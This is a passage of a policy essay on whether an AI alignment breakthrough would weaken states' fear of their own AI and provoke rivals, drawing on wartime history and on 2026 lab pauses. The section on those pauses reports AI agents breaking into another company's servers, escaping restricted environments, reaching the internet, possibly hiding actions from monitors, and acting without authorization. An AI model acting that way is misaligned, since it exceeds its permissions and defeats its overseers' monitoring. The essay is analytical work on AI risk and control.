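- Hitler and his generals had bad memories of gas from the First World War.
- They feared alienating foreign opinion, starting a chemical arms race and opening the way to gas attacks by Britain or another enemy.

He calls the last of these self-deterrence and considers it at least as plausible as the others. But the lack of a military advantage may explain more than he allows. German armies were winning these campaigns quickly without gas, and using it could have contaminated ground that their own troops were about to cross.

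The fear of British gas is also hard to distinguish from fear of retaliation. Britain was already at war with Germany and had chemical weapons, so a German planner could worry about them without hearing any threat. That worry counts as self-deterrence under Michaels's definition, but better defenses against British bombers would have eased it. Moral revulsion is an unlikely explanation for Germany's restraint, because the German government secretly gassed disabled patients from 1940 and went on to murder millions of Jews, many of them with gas.

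Several governments gave their populations gas masks before the Second World War, yet still refrained from using gas against each other. This may be only weak evidence that restraint survives better protection, because the enemy had masks too. Masks reduce the harm from retaliation, but when both sides have them, they also reduce what an attacker can gain by using gas. Protection that only the attacker had would not reduce that gain.

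German submarine policy in the First World War is a better example of a fear that stopped restraining a state. When German leaders first debated sinking merchant ships without warning, they worried that it would bring the United States into the war. Michaels notes that by the end of 1916, they had come to believe they could tolerate American entry. The navy had promised to defeat Britain within months, before American troops could make a difference. Germany began the campaign in February 1917, the United States declared war in April, and Britain did not collapse. Germany's self-deterrence ended because of a mistaken belief, as it might for a government that trusted a faulty alignment method.

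### Cuba and Berlin

American policy toward Cuba shows what can happen when leaders think they have found a way around the consequences they fear. In 1960 and 1961, US officials wanted to remove Fidel Castro. They had little fear of his army and worried more about what an open invasion would do to America's reputation. In February 1960, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, listed three options: a joint intervention with Latin American governments, an American invasion, and covert action. Latin American governments were unlikely to support the first, and the second would bring charges of aggression at the United Nations. Covert action might fail, but Burke thought it would at least spare the United States those charges.

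Secrecy therefore protected governments from blame rather than from missiles. In April 1961, it allowed John F. Kennedy to approve a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, an attack his government was unwilling to make openly. His adviser Arthur Schlesinger had warned him a week earlier that the world would hold the United States responsible despite any official denials, and that if the landing went badly, pressure would build for an open invasion. It did go badly, but Kennedy refused to send in American forces.

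This episode resembles an alignment breakthrough in several ways, though Michaels does not compare it to AI. The government held back because of consequences that no enemy had threatened. It then found a method that seemed to remove most of them, went ahead, and learned that the method did not work. After the failure, the government was still cautious enough to limit the damage. A government that trusted a faulty alignment method might not be able to correct its mistake.

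In October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers considered attacking Cuba again, this time because the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. Kennedy repeatedly worried that the Soviets would respond by seizing West Berlin. He was thinking of 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted that such worldwide problems "may have been a deterrent to my enthusiasm for an invasion of Cuba."

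The Soviet government's public warning on September 11 threatened nuclear retaliation only vaguely and did not mention Berlin. Michaels therefore classifies Kennedy's fear as self-deterrence. He adds that if Nikita Khrushchev had known how much Kennedy worried about Berlin, a threat to seize it might have been enough to prevent an invasion, making the missiles unnecessary.

This is a weak case for comparison with AI, because Khrushchev could have turned Kennedy's fear into an ordinary deterrent threat simply by announcing it. The harm would have come from Soviet troops responding to an American attack, and Khrushchev had been pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin since 1958. An adversary has no such control over whether a state's own AI escapes. Kennedy's fear does resemble fear of one's own AI in that a missile shield over the United States would not have removed it, since the Soviet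 army could have taken West Berlin without firing a missile at America.

Concern for reputation more clearly influenced the kind of action Kennedy chose. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that attacking Cuba without notice would "alienate a great part of the civilized world," and others compared such an attack to Pearl Harbor. Michaels thinks this was largely why Kennedy rejected a surprise air strike. The administration chose a blockade partly because it expected a blockade to damage its alliances less. Self-deterrence made the American response milder without preventing it, and the danger of nuclear war would have encouraged caution in any case.

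### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest historical parallel to AI that might escape its makers' control, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced their use, ordered the military to plan for disposing of its stocks, and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines, all before the Soviet Union had agreed to similar limits.

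Fear of retaliation does not explain Nixon's decision well, because he gave up biological weapons themselves and not just the option of using them first. But the United States gave up little, since it had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and its military saw limited use for germs that work slowly and depend on the weather. It also had an interest in discouraging weapons that poorer countries could afford, and Nixon was facing criticism over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

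Most of the American arsenal was also unlikely to cause an epidemic, since agents such as anthrax and tularemia do not readily spread from person to person. Nixon may have sincerely feared epidemics, but that fear alone would probably not have made him give up these weapons if his generals had badly wanted them.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons. It then secretly expanded its own program until the program employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, the program produced smallpox, which is highly contagious. Soviet scientists knew as well as American ones what an epidemic could do. Their government may have believed that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. If so, it was like a country in the RAND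 model that thinks its rival is already racing, so the shared danger is no longer a reason to hold back.

The United States did not revive its biological weapons program after 1969, even though it continued to work on vaccines and other defenses that should have made such weapons somewhat less dangerous to their owner. If fear of uncontrollable consequences had been the main obstacle, this progress might have renewed interest in them. A treaty, public opinion and the lack of a military need remained obstacles. A state might likewise continue to show restraint after an alignment breakthrough if it had other strong reasons to, but a superintelligence would be much more useful to a government than anthrax was to the Nixon administration.

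### Survey experiments

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is a longer record of restraint than for any other weapon discussed here. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes the two usual explanations, the risk of nuclear retaliation and moral objections. Self-deterrence overlaps with the moral explanation, because leaders may fear how people with moral objections would react. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by surveying the public about hypothetical crises, many involving an enemy without nuclear weapons.

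In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical US strike, nuclear or conventional, on a remote site where a terrorist group was building a nuclear weapon. The expected number of civilian deaths was the same for both options, but the researchers varied the odds of success between respondents. When both options had a 90 percent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional option had only a 45 percent chance, about half did.

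Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons that offered no advantage, but roughly three in ten appear to have cared more about improving the odds of success than about avoiding nuclear weapons. Press and his co-authors conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that its attitudes depend largely on how useful the weapons are militarily.

The experiment changed the benefit of using the weapon but not its dangers. It therefore shows that a large enough benefit can outweigh self-deterrence, but it does not test the effect of removing the fear itself. An alignment breakthrough would both raise the benefit and remove the fear, because a superintelligence that follows orders is more useful to its owner and also safer.

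The respondents who opposed American nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies later. This fear is self-deterrence because no adversary in the story had threatened such an attack. But a missile shield might stop one, so it could weaken this form of self-deterrence as well as the fear of retaliation, though it would do little for allies it did not cover.

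Sagan and Valentino posed a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), using a scenario based on Harry Truman's decision in 1945. The United States is at war with Iran and can either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Nearly 60 percent of the Americans surveyed approved of the bombing even when told it would kill 2 million civilians. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, using variations of this scenario. The results depended heavily on the context and on the person answering, and the article warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

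A researcher writing for Lawfare ran similar experiments in the United States and India, randomly varying which country used a nuclear weapon against a target that had none. Support for nuclear use ranged from 37 to 54 percent even when a foreign country used the weapon, and people supported a strike by an ally no less than one by their own government.

Respondents in these surveys did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation by the target, so the surveys are a fairly clean test of self-deterrence. The results may not apply to an enemy that can retaliate. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, one of the researchers behind the Iran scenario warned against applying its findings to North Korea, which could retaliate against South Korea, Japan and American troops in the region.

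A more serious problem is that ordinary people do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and later research has found that their views differ significantly from those of political and military elites. In the Iran scenario, the military's top commanders offered no opinion, whereas real officials and experts would probably object loudly to a nuclear attack. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also criticize fictitious scenarios with no real political stakes. Their own experiment, conducted before the 2016 US presidential election, used real statements by Donald Trump about nuclear weapons.

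Leaders' behavior also suggests that the surveys underestimate restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although all three wars went badly. Fear of retaliation may explain some of this restraint, because North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies. But if governments were as willing to use nuclear weapons as half of these respondents, one of them would probably have done so by now.

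### The AI pauses of 2026

The first substantial evidence of AI developers holding back because of what their own systems might do came in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models.

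During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although it had found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

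In this small example, OpenAI paused because it was worried about its own AI and resumed once it trusted its safeguards. The repairs made escape harder but did not necessarily make the AI less inclined to try. If 11 days of such work was enough for OpenAI to resume, an alignment breakthrough that removed the inclination could probably end a much longer pause.

OpenAI's confidence may also have been premature. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

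On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. Fear of losing control was probably one motive, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and a legal risk. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of those organizations might have had reason to sue.

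Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether fear of its own AI holds a laboratory back. In February 2026, it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company with such a rule may fear its own AI, but that fear will not stop development unless the company is well ahead.

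On November 30, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. He made the announcement in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose first part had called in September for slower development across the industry. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

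Anthropic's delay is better evidence of self-deterrence than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic says it acted before anything had gone wrong. But only part of the delay was for alignment. The other main purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. Fear of theft is fear of an adversary, and an alignment breakthrough would not make the model harder to steal.

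The delay was also limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, although Anthropic said it would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI could help develop future models. This short wait is a direct response to the danger of AI systems improving their successors without human control.

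Commercial motives are hard to separate from these decisions. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, so it had reason to avoid a delay that might disappoint investors. But a reputation for safety can attract customers, and Amodei wanted federal laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would loosen as safety methods improved. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it would rather never build superintelligence than sacrifice human control over the future, a choice it has not yet had to make.

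Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His fear of AI gives him a reason to go more slowly, but his fear of rivals gives him a reason to keep going, as in the models of the race. He is also optimistic about alignment. A company that expects to solve the problem in time has less reason to stop now, so a breakthrough may have part of its effect before it happens.

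All of these pauses lasted weeks, and most followed an incident. They suggest that fear of losing control can restrain a developer, but they don't show that it could restrain a company for long, or a government at all. A developer might be much more cautious with a system that it thought could kill everyone than with today's systems, which have broken into other companies' computers.

### What governments have done

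The US government has shown less restraint than the companies. In September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any international regulation that might "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said "we have to be careful." His remarks suggest he sees some danger but does not consider it a reason to slow down.

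Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.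 These aims reflect some fear of accidents, but none of them requires either country to build AI more slowly. China's description of the talks, in the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), does not suggest a slowdown either.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This is the closest the two governments have come to limiting themselves out of concern about their own systems, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the summit. It also covers only how they use AI, not how powerful an AI they build.

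Even that limit may be hard to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." A deadly accident does not always make a government reconsider. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons program for more than a decade.

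## How the rival responds and which loss is less stable

There is little evidence so far that governments hold back out of fear of their own AI. A rival may still count on that fear, and the danger of losing it depends partly on how the rival responds. Rivals also respond to missile shields, but from a different position.

### How the two lost restraints differ

An AI that escapes its makers' control does damage without anyone ordering it, whereas retaliation and sabotage require a government that will go through with them. A shield therefore removes a threat that depended on the rival's resolve, but leaves some harms that need no further decision, such as the smoke from burning cities. By contrast, an alignment breakthrough removes the danger of an escaped AI and leaves threats that the leader might take for bluffs. Delaney sees this risk in China's case, because China has issued many "final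 warnings" without following through. He thinks China could show that it was serious by starting with mild sabotage and gradually escalating, but the leader would then learn of China's resolve only through attacks.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because an automatic harm restrains a government only if that government believes it will happen. A rival's threats are also easier to believe when it expects to lose its independence, because it then has strong reasons to act.

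A rival that relies on retaliation can wait until the leader attacks, as long as enough of its weapons would survive, but a rival that relies on sabotage has to act before the leader succeeds. If it is unsure how much time it has, it may attack too early, against a project that was years from completion or would have failed anyway.

The deadline is strict only if a finished superintelligence would end the rival's ability to retaliate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that this is unlikely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance, and he considers a near-perfect missile defense even harder. A missile defense can also impose a deadline, because a small nuclear power may be unable to build enough new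 missiles before the leader finishes the system.

Satellites can photograph radars and interceptor sites, which made it practical for the ABM Treaty to limit their number. Counting interceptors doesn't show how well they work, but it gives both sides some shared facts. Satellites can't detect a government's confidence in its AI, so a rival could miss a real breakthrough. It could also imagine one that had not happened and attack a leader that was still cautious.

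Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks leaders' beliefs about progress toward AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. A hidden change in the leader's confidence would add to this ambiguity. The rival would have to infer the change from behavior, such as shorter safety tests or a decision to let AI run weapons research with little supervision.

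A rival can repair much of the damage a shield does to its deterrent. The simplest way is to add warheads, as McNamara expected the Soviet Union to do. Fearon also mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, uncrewed submarines, and small nuclear devices that a state could smuggle into its adversary's territory in advance. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, is an existing example. Some of these repairs are dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city, for instance, would be harder to guard than one in a silo.

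Restoring the leader's fear of its own AI is harder. Extra missiles or hackers would give the leader something else to fear, but they would not make its AI more likely to escape. To bring back the old fear, the rival would have to make the leader doubt its models. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American models during training, or claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use them for sensitive military work.

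A false claim of tampering would take little effort, but the leader might check its models and dismiss the claim. If the rival really did tamper with the models and the leader went ahead anyway, the rival might cause the accident it feared.

### The rival's expected loss

An illustration with invented figures shows how a breakthrough could change the rival's position. Suppose that the rival would lose 100 if the leader's AI escaped control, and 80 if the leader kept control and used the AI to dominate it. The rival's expected loss is

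q × (100 × (1 − a) + 80 × a)

where a is the chance that the AI is aligned and q is the chance that the leader deploys it.

| Illustration | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is aligned | 50 percent | 95 percent |
| Rival's loss if the leader deploys | 90 | 81 |
| Chance that the leader deploys | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Rival's expected loss | 18 | 65 |

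Deployment now harms the rival slightly less, because domination is not quite as bad as a runaway AI. But the leader is now four times as likely to deploy, so the rival's expected loss more than triples.

Whether the rival attacks depends on how much loss an attack would prevent and how much it would cause. Suppose sabotage would halve the chance of deployment, but the risk of retaliation would add an expected loss of 20 points. Before the breakthrough, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 9 points, so the rival holds back. Afterward, it would prevent about 32, so the rival attacks.

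The result reverses if the breakthrough hardly changes the leader's behavior. With the other figures unchanged, the rival's expected loss falls if the new chance of deployment is below about 22 percent. It also falls if the leader was already more than 90 percent likely to deploy, because that chance cannot then rise enough to outweigh the added safety. If the leader was already certain to deploy, as in Tan's race, the rival's expected loss falls from 90 to 81.

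A rival with little to fear from the leader would also welcome the breakthrough. Even if the chance of deployment rose to 80 percent, the rival would be better off as long as its expected loss from an aligned AI was below about 9. This would be true if its loss from domination was still 80 but it saw only a 10 percent chance that the leader would try to dominate it. Delaney gives one reason for such optimism. A state able to defeat every opponent might still decide that domination wasn't worthwhile, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and sacrifice gains from trade. But a government that considered its own fall as bad as a runaway AI would set both losses at 100, and better alignment would then bring it no benefit.

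A shield gives the rival no such benefit, because interceptors don't reduce the damage from the leader's attack. If a shield raised the chance of a nuclear attack on the rival from 1 to 5 percent, and the rival would lose 100 units in an attack, its expected loss would rise from 1 to 5 units. But the rival could lower that chance again by adding warheads, which is usually safer than attacking a nuclear power.

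### Preventive war and the commitment problem

Political scientists call a war "preventive" when a state starts it because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traced such wars to a commitment problem. War is costly, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince the other side that it will keep the bargain once it can get more by breaking it.

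Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war today would leave each with 40, because each would lose 10 of its 50 in the fighting. Both would do better to keep 50 each. But after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could take all but 5. The rival attacks now because 40 is better than the 5 it may be left with later, even though neither side has misunderstood the other.

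Fear of losing control can ease this problem, although Fearon was not writing about AI. While the leader fears its own AI, other states can believe its promise not to build a superintelligence, because keeping the promise is in the leader's own interest. After a breakthrough, the rival loses this guarantee, which it never had to negotiate for, and the promise depends on goodwill, treaties or threats.

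A missile shield creates a commitment problem too, because its owner cannot easily promise not to exploit it. But a shield takes years to build, and a large rival can offset it in the meantime, so the rival has less to gain from attacking immediately. The United States and the Soviet Union had time to negotiate the ABM Treaty before either had a nationwide defense.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest to describing the danger that would remain after a breakthrough. They write that even if an international agreement fully solved the problem of losing control, other states could still feel pressure to act before falling too far behind. The stronger claim, that solving this problem could increase the pressure, is an inference and depends on the leader becoming more likely to deploy.

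Fearon himself is skeptical that AI would shift power far enough to justify a preventive attack. In his 2025 chapter, he points out that North Korea is much weaker than the United States but can deter an invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He expects nuclear weapons to deter a state with AGI too. Conflicts between nuclear powers would still resemble auctions, in which the side that cares more can accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and the richer or better-armed side would not automatically win. If he is right, the rival's loss from domination in the illustration should be well below 80.

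But the rival might not see it this way, and a mistaken fear can still provoke an attack. Mueller notes that the AI race will lead to war only if AI gives some leader a motive to attack and that leader decides that attacking is worth the consequences. A breakthrough could supply the motive without persuading the leader that an attack is worth it.

Like Delaney, Mueller thinks China might copy American AI instead of attacking it. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. An alignment breakthrough they believed in would weaken this doubt.

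### Whether surviving threats make the breakthrough safer

Losing self-deterrence may seem safer than losing the fear of retaliation, because a rival can still threaten to sabotage an aligned AI project. But it can also be less stable, because a bolder leader makes the rival more likely to carry out that threat. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different dangers.

Suppose that after a breakthrough, the leader has an 80 percent chance of trying to build a superintelligence if nobody threatens it. Threats of sabotage reduce this to 50 percent, and the rival stops half of the attempts by force. For simplicity, assume that the remaining attempts all succeed.

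| Illustration | Leader attempts it | Leader succeeds | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough, with threats | 20 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| After the breakthrough, with threats | 50 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| After the breakthrough, without threats | 80 percent | 80 percent | 0 percent |

The threats make the breakthrough much safer for a rival that fears domination. They also create a 25 percent chance of an attack that could start a war, compared with 10 percent before the breakthrough. The rival may accept this trade, but other countries would also face the danger of nuclear war without having chosen it.

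A threat that deterred the leader completely would avoid the trade, since the rival would never have to carry it out. The threat of retaliation came close to this during the Cold War, because each side knew roughly what weapons the other had and could still fire back after an attack. The threat of sabotage is less likely to deter completely when the leader doubts the rival's resolve and neither side knows where the limit is.

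An alignment breakthrough is therefore probably the less stable loss if the two states are large nuclear powers, both expect superintelligence to be decisive, and fear of losing control had been holding the leader back. The rival would have to act before a deadline and on poor information, and it would have no good way to restore that fear. A shield may be worse for a small nuclear power that cannot add warheads quickly, or in a severe crisis, when it increases the advantage of striking first. If the leader was never very afraid of its own AI, the breakthrough would change little.

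### Sharing the technique

Reagan offered to share his shield to solve the problem it created. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he promised Mikhail Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could have the benefits of SDI once it was ready. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery.

His doubt was reasonable. The United States would have had to keep its promise years later, under another president, when it already had its shield and the Soviet Union had less to bargain with. Even if the Americans had kept it, the two countries might have been no safer. Glaser thought that states with excellent shields would live in fear of small changes. Each side could also have learned from the designs how to defeat the other's defenses.

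An alignment technique might be easier to share. The leader could hand over the research immediately, and making the rival's AI safer would also protect the leader from a catastrophe. But some of the research might help the rival build a more powerful AI, which would reduce the leader's advantage.

Whether sharing benefits the leader depends on what the rival would do without it. In the illustration based on the RAND model, a leader that keeps its breakthrough to itself gets 66 if the rival holds back. Sharing removes the rival's reason for caution, so both race and each gets 50. But if fear of domination would make the rival race with an unsafe AI anyway, each gets 30 without sharing and 50 with it. Sharing would also remove the saviour premium, the leader's extra reason to hurry when it thinks its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own.

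A shared alignment technique does not protect the rival from being far behind. Access to the leader's AI would do more. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with a tamper-resistant processor that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules. A state could use such chips to run the leader's best models privately but could not copy them, and the leader could not withdraw access later. Unlike Reagan's promise, this sharing could take effect before the leader became dominant. But it would be difficult to get the chips themselves to enforce sharing, and Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely have to enforce it by other means.

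They call arrangements of this kind balance-of-power guarantees. Other examples are limits on computing power and a system that lets each bloc disable many of the other's AI chips. A leader would much prefer the alternative, a sovereignty guarantee, in which it keeps its technological lead but promises not to build weapons that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

A lagging state has good reason to demand the first kind early, because it may be too weak to renegotiate by the time somebody invents an unforeseen weapon. An alignment breakthrough would probably leave it less time to bargain.

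### Demonstrating restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It identifies two obstacles. The power shift problem is that penalties which look large today may seem trivial to a country with a superintelligence. The type shift problem is that the leading country's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because overwhelming power changes the people already there.

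Their model is a commitment problem with hidden intentions. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and can exploit the rival. The rival loses more than c if it is exploited, so it will fight if it is certain that this will happen.

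Patell and Guest show that paying a large sum in advance reveals nothing about the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader would pay too, because it also wants to avoid a war and expects to gain from domination. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it must be at least as large as that gain. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion.

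A larger penalty might come from placing valuable assets with a third party. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement would work only if the chips remained valuable and the United States could not take them back by force.

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which are ways to make domination difficult or impossible. One example is Delaney's suggested rule against an AI helping to overthrow foreign governments. An alignment breakthrough would make such a rule more dependable, but the rival would still need to know that the leader had not retrained the AI or hidden another one without the rule. Anyone with access to a model's weights can undo many current methods for making it refuse requests, for little money. An AI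 that obeyed the rule might also help with ordinary research that leads to new weapons.

The leader would then have to ensure that each AI passed the rule on to the next one it helped build. Patell and Guest warn that this could mean deliberately making AI systems harder to correct. Developers want to be able to change an AI's goals in case something goes wrong, so a guarantee strong enough to satisfy the rival could bring back some of the danger the breakthrough had removed.

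Another proposal is "active shields," weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from a 1987 work by the engineer Eric Drexler. A missile interceptor would qualify because it fires only after the enemy launches, but it could still support a first strike by stopping the enemy's retaliation. The rule would therefore also have to cover the leader's offensive weapons. Patell and Guest require it to apply to a large part of the arsenal, and they recognize that a government might try to fake an attack so that its own weapons could fire.

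More conventional measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how an AI should behave, and giving Congress more control over decisions to use force. The details of such laws would matter. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by autonomous weapons.

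Patell and Guest think that reassurance becomes much easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will achieve one, or that the United States would use one against it. The earlier illustration supports this. After the breakthrough, the rival attacks if it is sure that the leader will dominate it, but sabotage is no longer worthwhile if it thinks the chance of this is below about 59 percent. A leader could therefore prevent an attack without making the rival feel safe.

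Reassurance could also alarm the rival. Patell and Guest note that new rules on secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are close. Similarly, if the leader promised not to misuse a perfectly obedient AI, the rival would learn that the leader now trusts its AI.

### Changing what the winner gains

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives in the race. The first, private liability, would require a state to post a large sum through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI. The state would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This cost would not cancel out, because only the first mover would pay it.

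Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, where D is the harm a catastrophe would cause each state. He acknowledges that nobody could post that much if D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller amount would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

His formula does not quite match this rule. It multiplies the liability by the chance of misalignment, but a state without a certificate would forfeit the money even if its AI were safe. If forfeiture is certain, the necessary sum is only 2(1 − π)D, where π is the chance that the AGI is aligned. With D at 100, this is 100 instead of 200 when π is 0.5, and 20 when π is 0.9.

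Liability would do little to reduce the rival's fear of domination, because a leader with a genuine breakthrough could get the certificate, recover its money and then use its AI against the rival.

Tan's second remedy, prize-sharing, addresses this fear more directly. Under a "windfall clause," the winner would have to give the other state a share S of the gains. Tan finds that states would no longer deploy earlier than a planner acting for both would want if S were at least

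(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where I is the cost of deployment. With I at 10 and D at 100, the necessary share is about 45 percent when π is 0.5 and 33 percent when π is 0.9. It approaches zero as the AGI becomes perfectly safe, because Tan chose the share to prevent premature deployment. A rival worried about domination might need a larger share after a breakthrough, when the leader is more likely to deploy.

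The winner would also have to pay after it became dominant, when it could most easily refuse. Prize-sharing therefore has the same commitment problem as Reagan's offer unless the rival receives something valuable in advance. Liability is easier to enforce in this respect, because a custodian already holds the money.

### Riding out the transition

The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller relies less on promises. It aims to avoid a disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

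Resilience makes sabotage less useful. In the illustration, suppose sabotage could cut the chance of deployment by only a quarter instead of a half. After the breakthrough, it would reduce the rival's expected loss by about 16 points, less than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking, so the rival would hold back. But its expected loss would still be 65, giving it strong reason to look for a better way to attack. Mueller also notes that defenses deter poorly when attacks take few resources. If a cyberattack took only 5 points from the rival, it would still be worth trying.

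Countermeasures could reduce the rival's fear if the rival developed them too. A state that could withstand AI-enabled weapons would have less to lose from the leader's superintelligence. If countermeasures cut the rival's loss under domination from 80 to below about 47, the rival would not attack even if sabotage still worked half the time. The rival could develop them without trusting the leader or knowing how confident the leader was in its AI. Some of the work would be the same as for a missile shield, including submarines that are harder to find, more decoys, and command systems that hackers cannot reach from outside.
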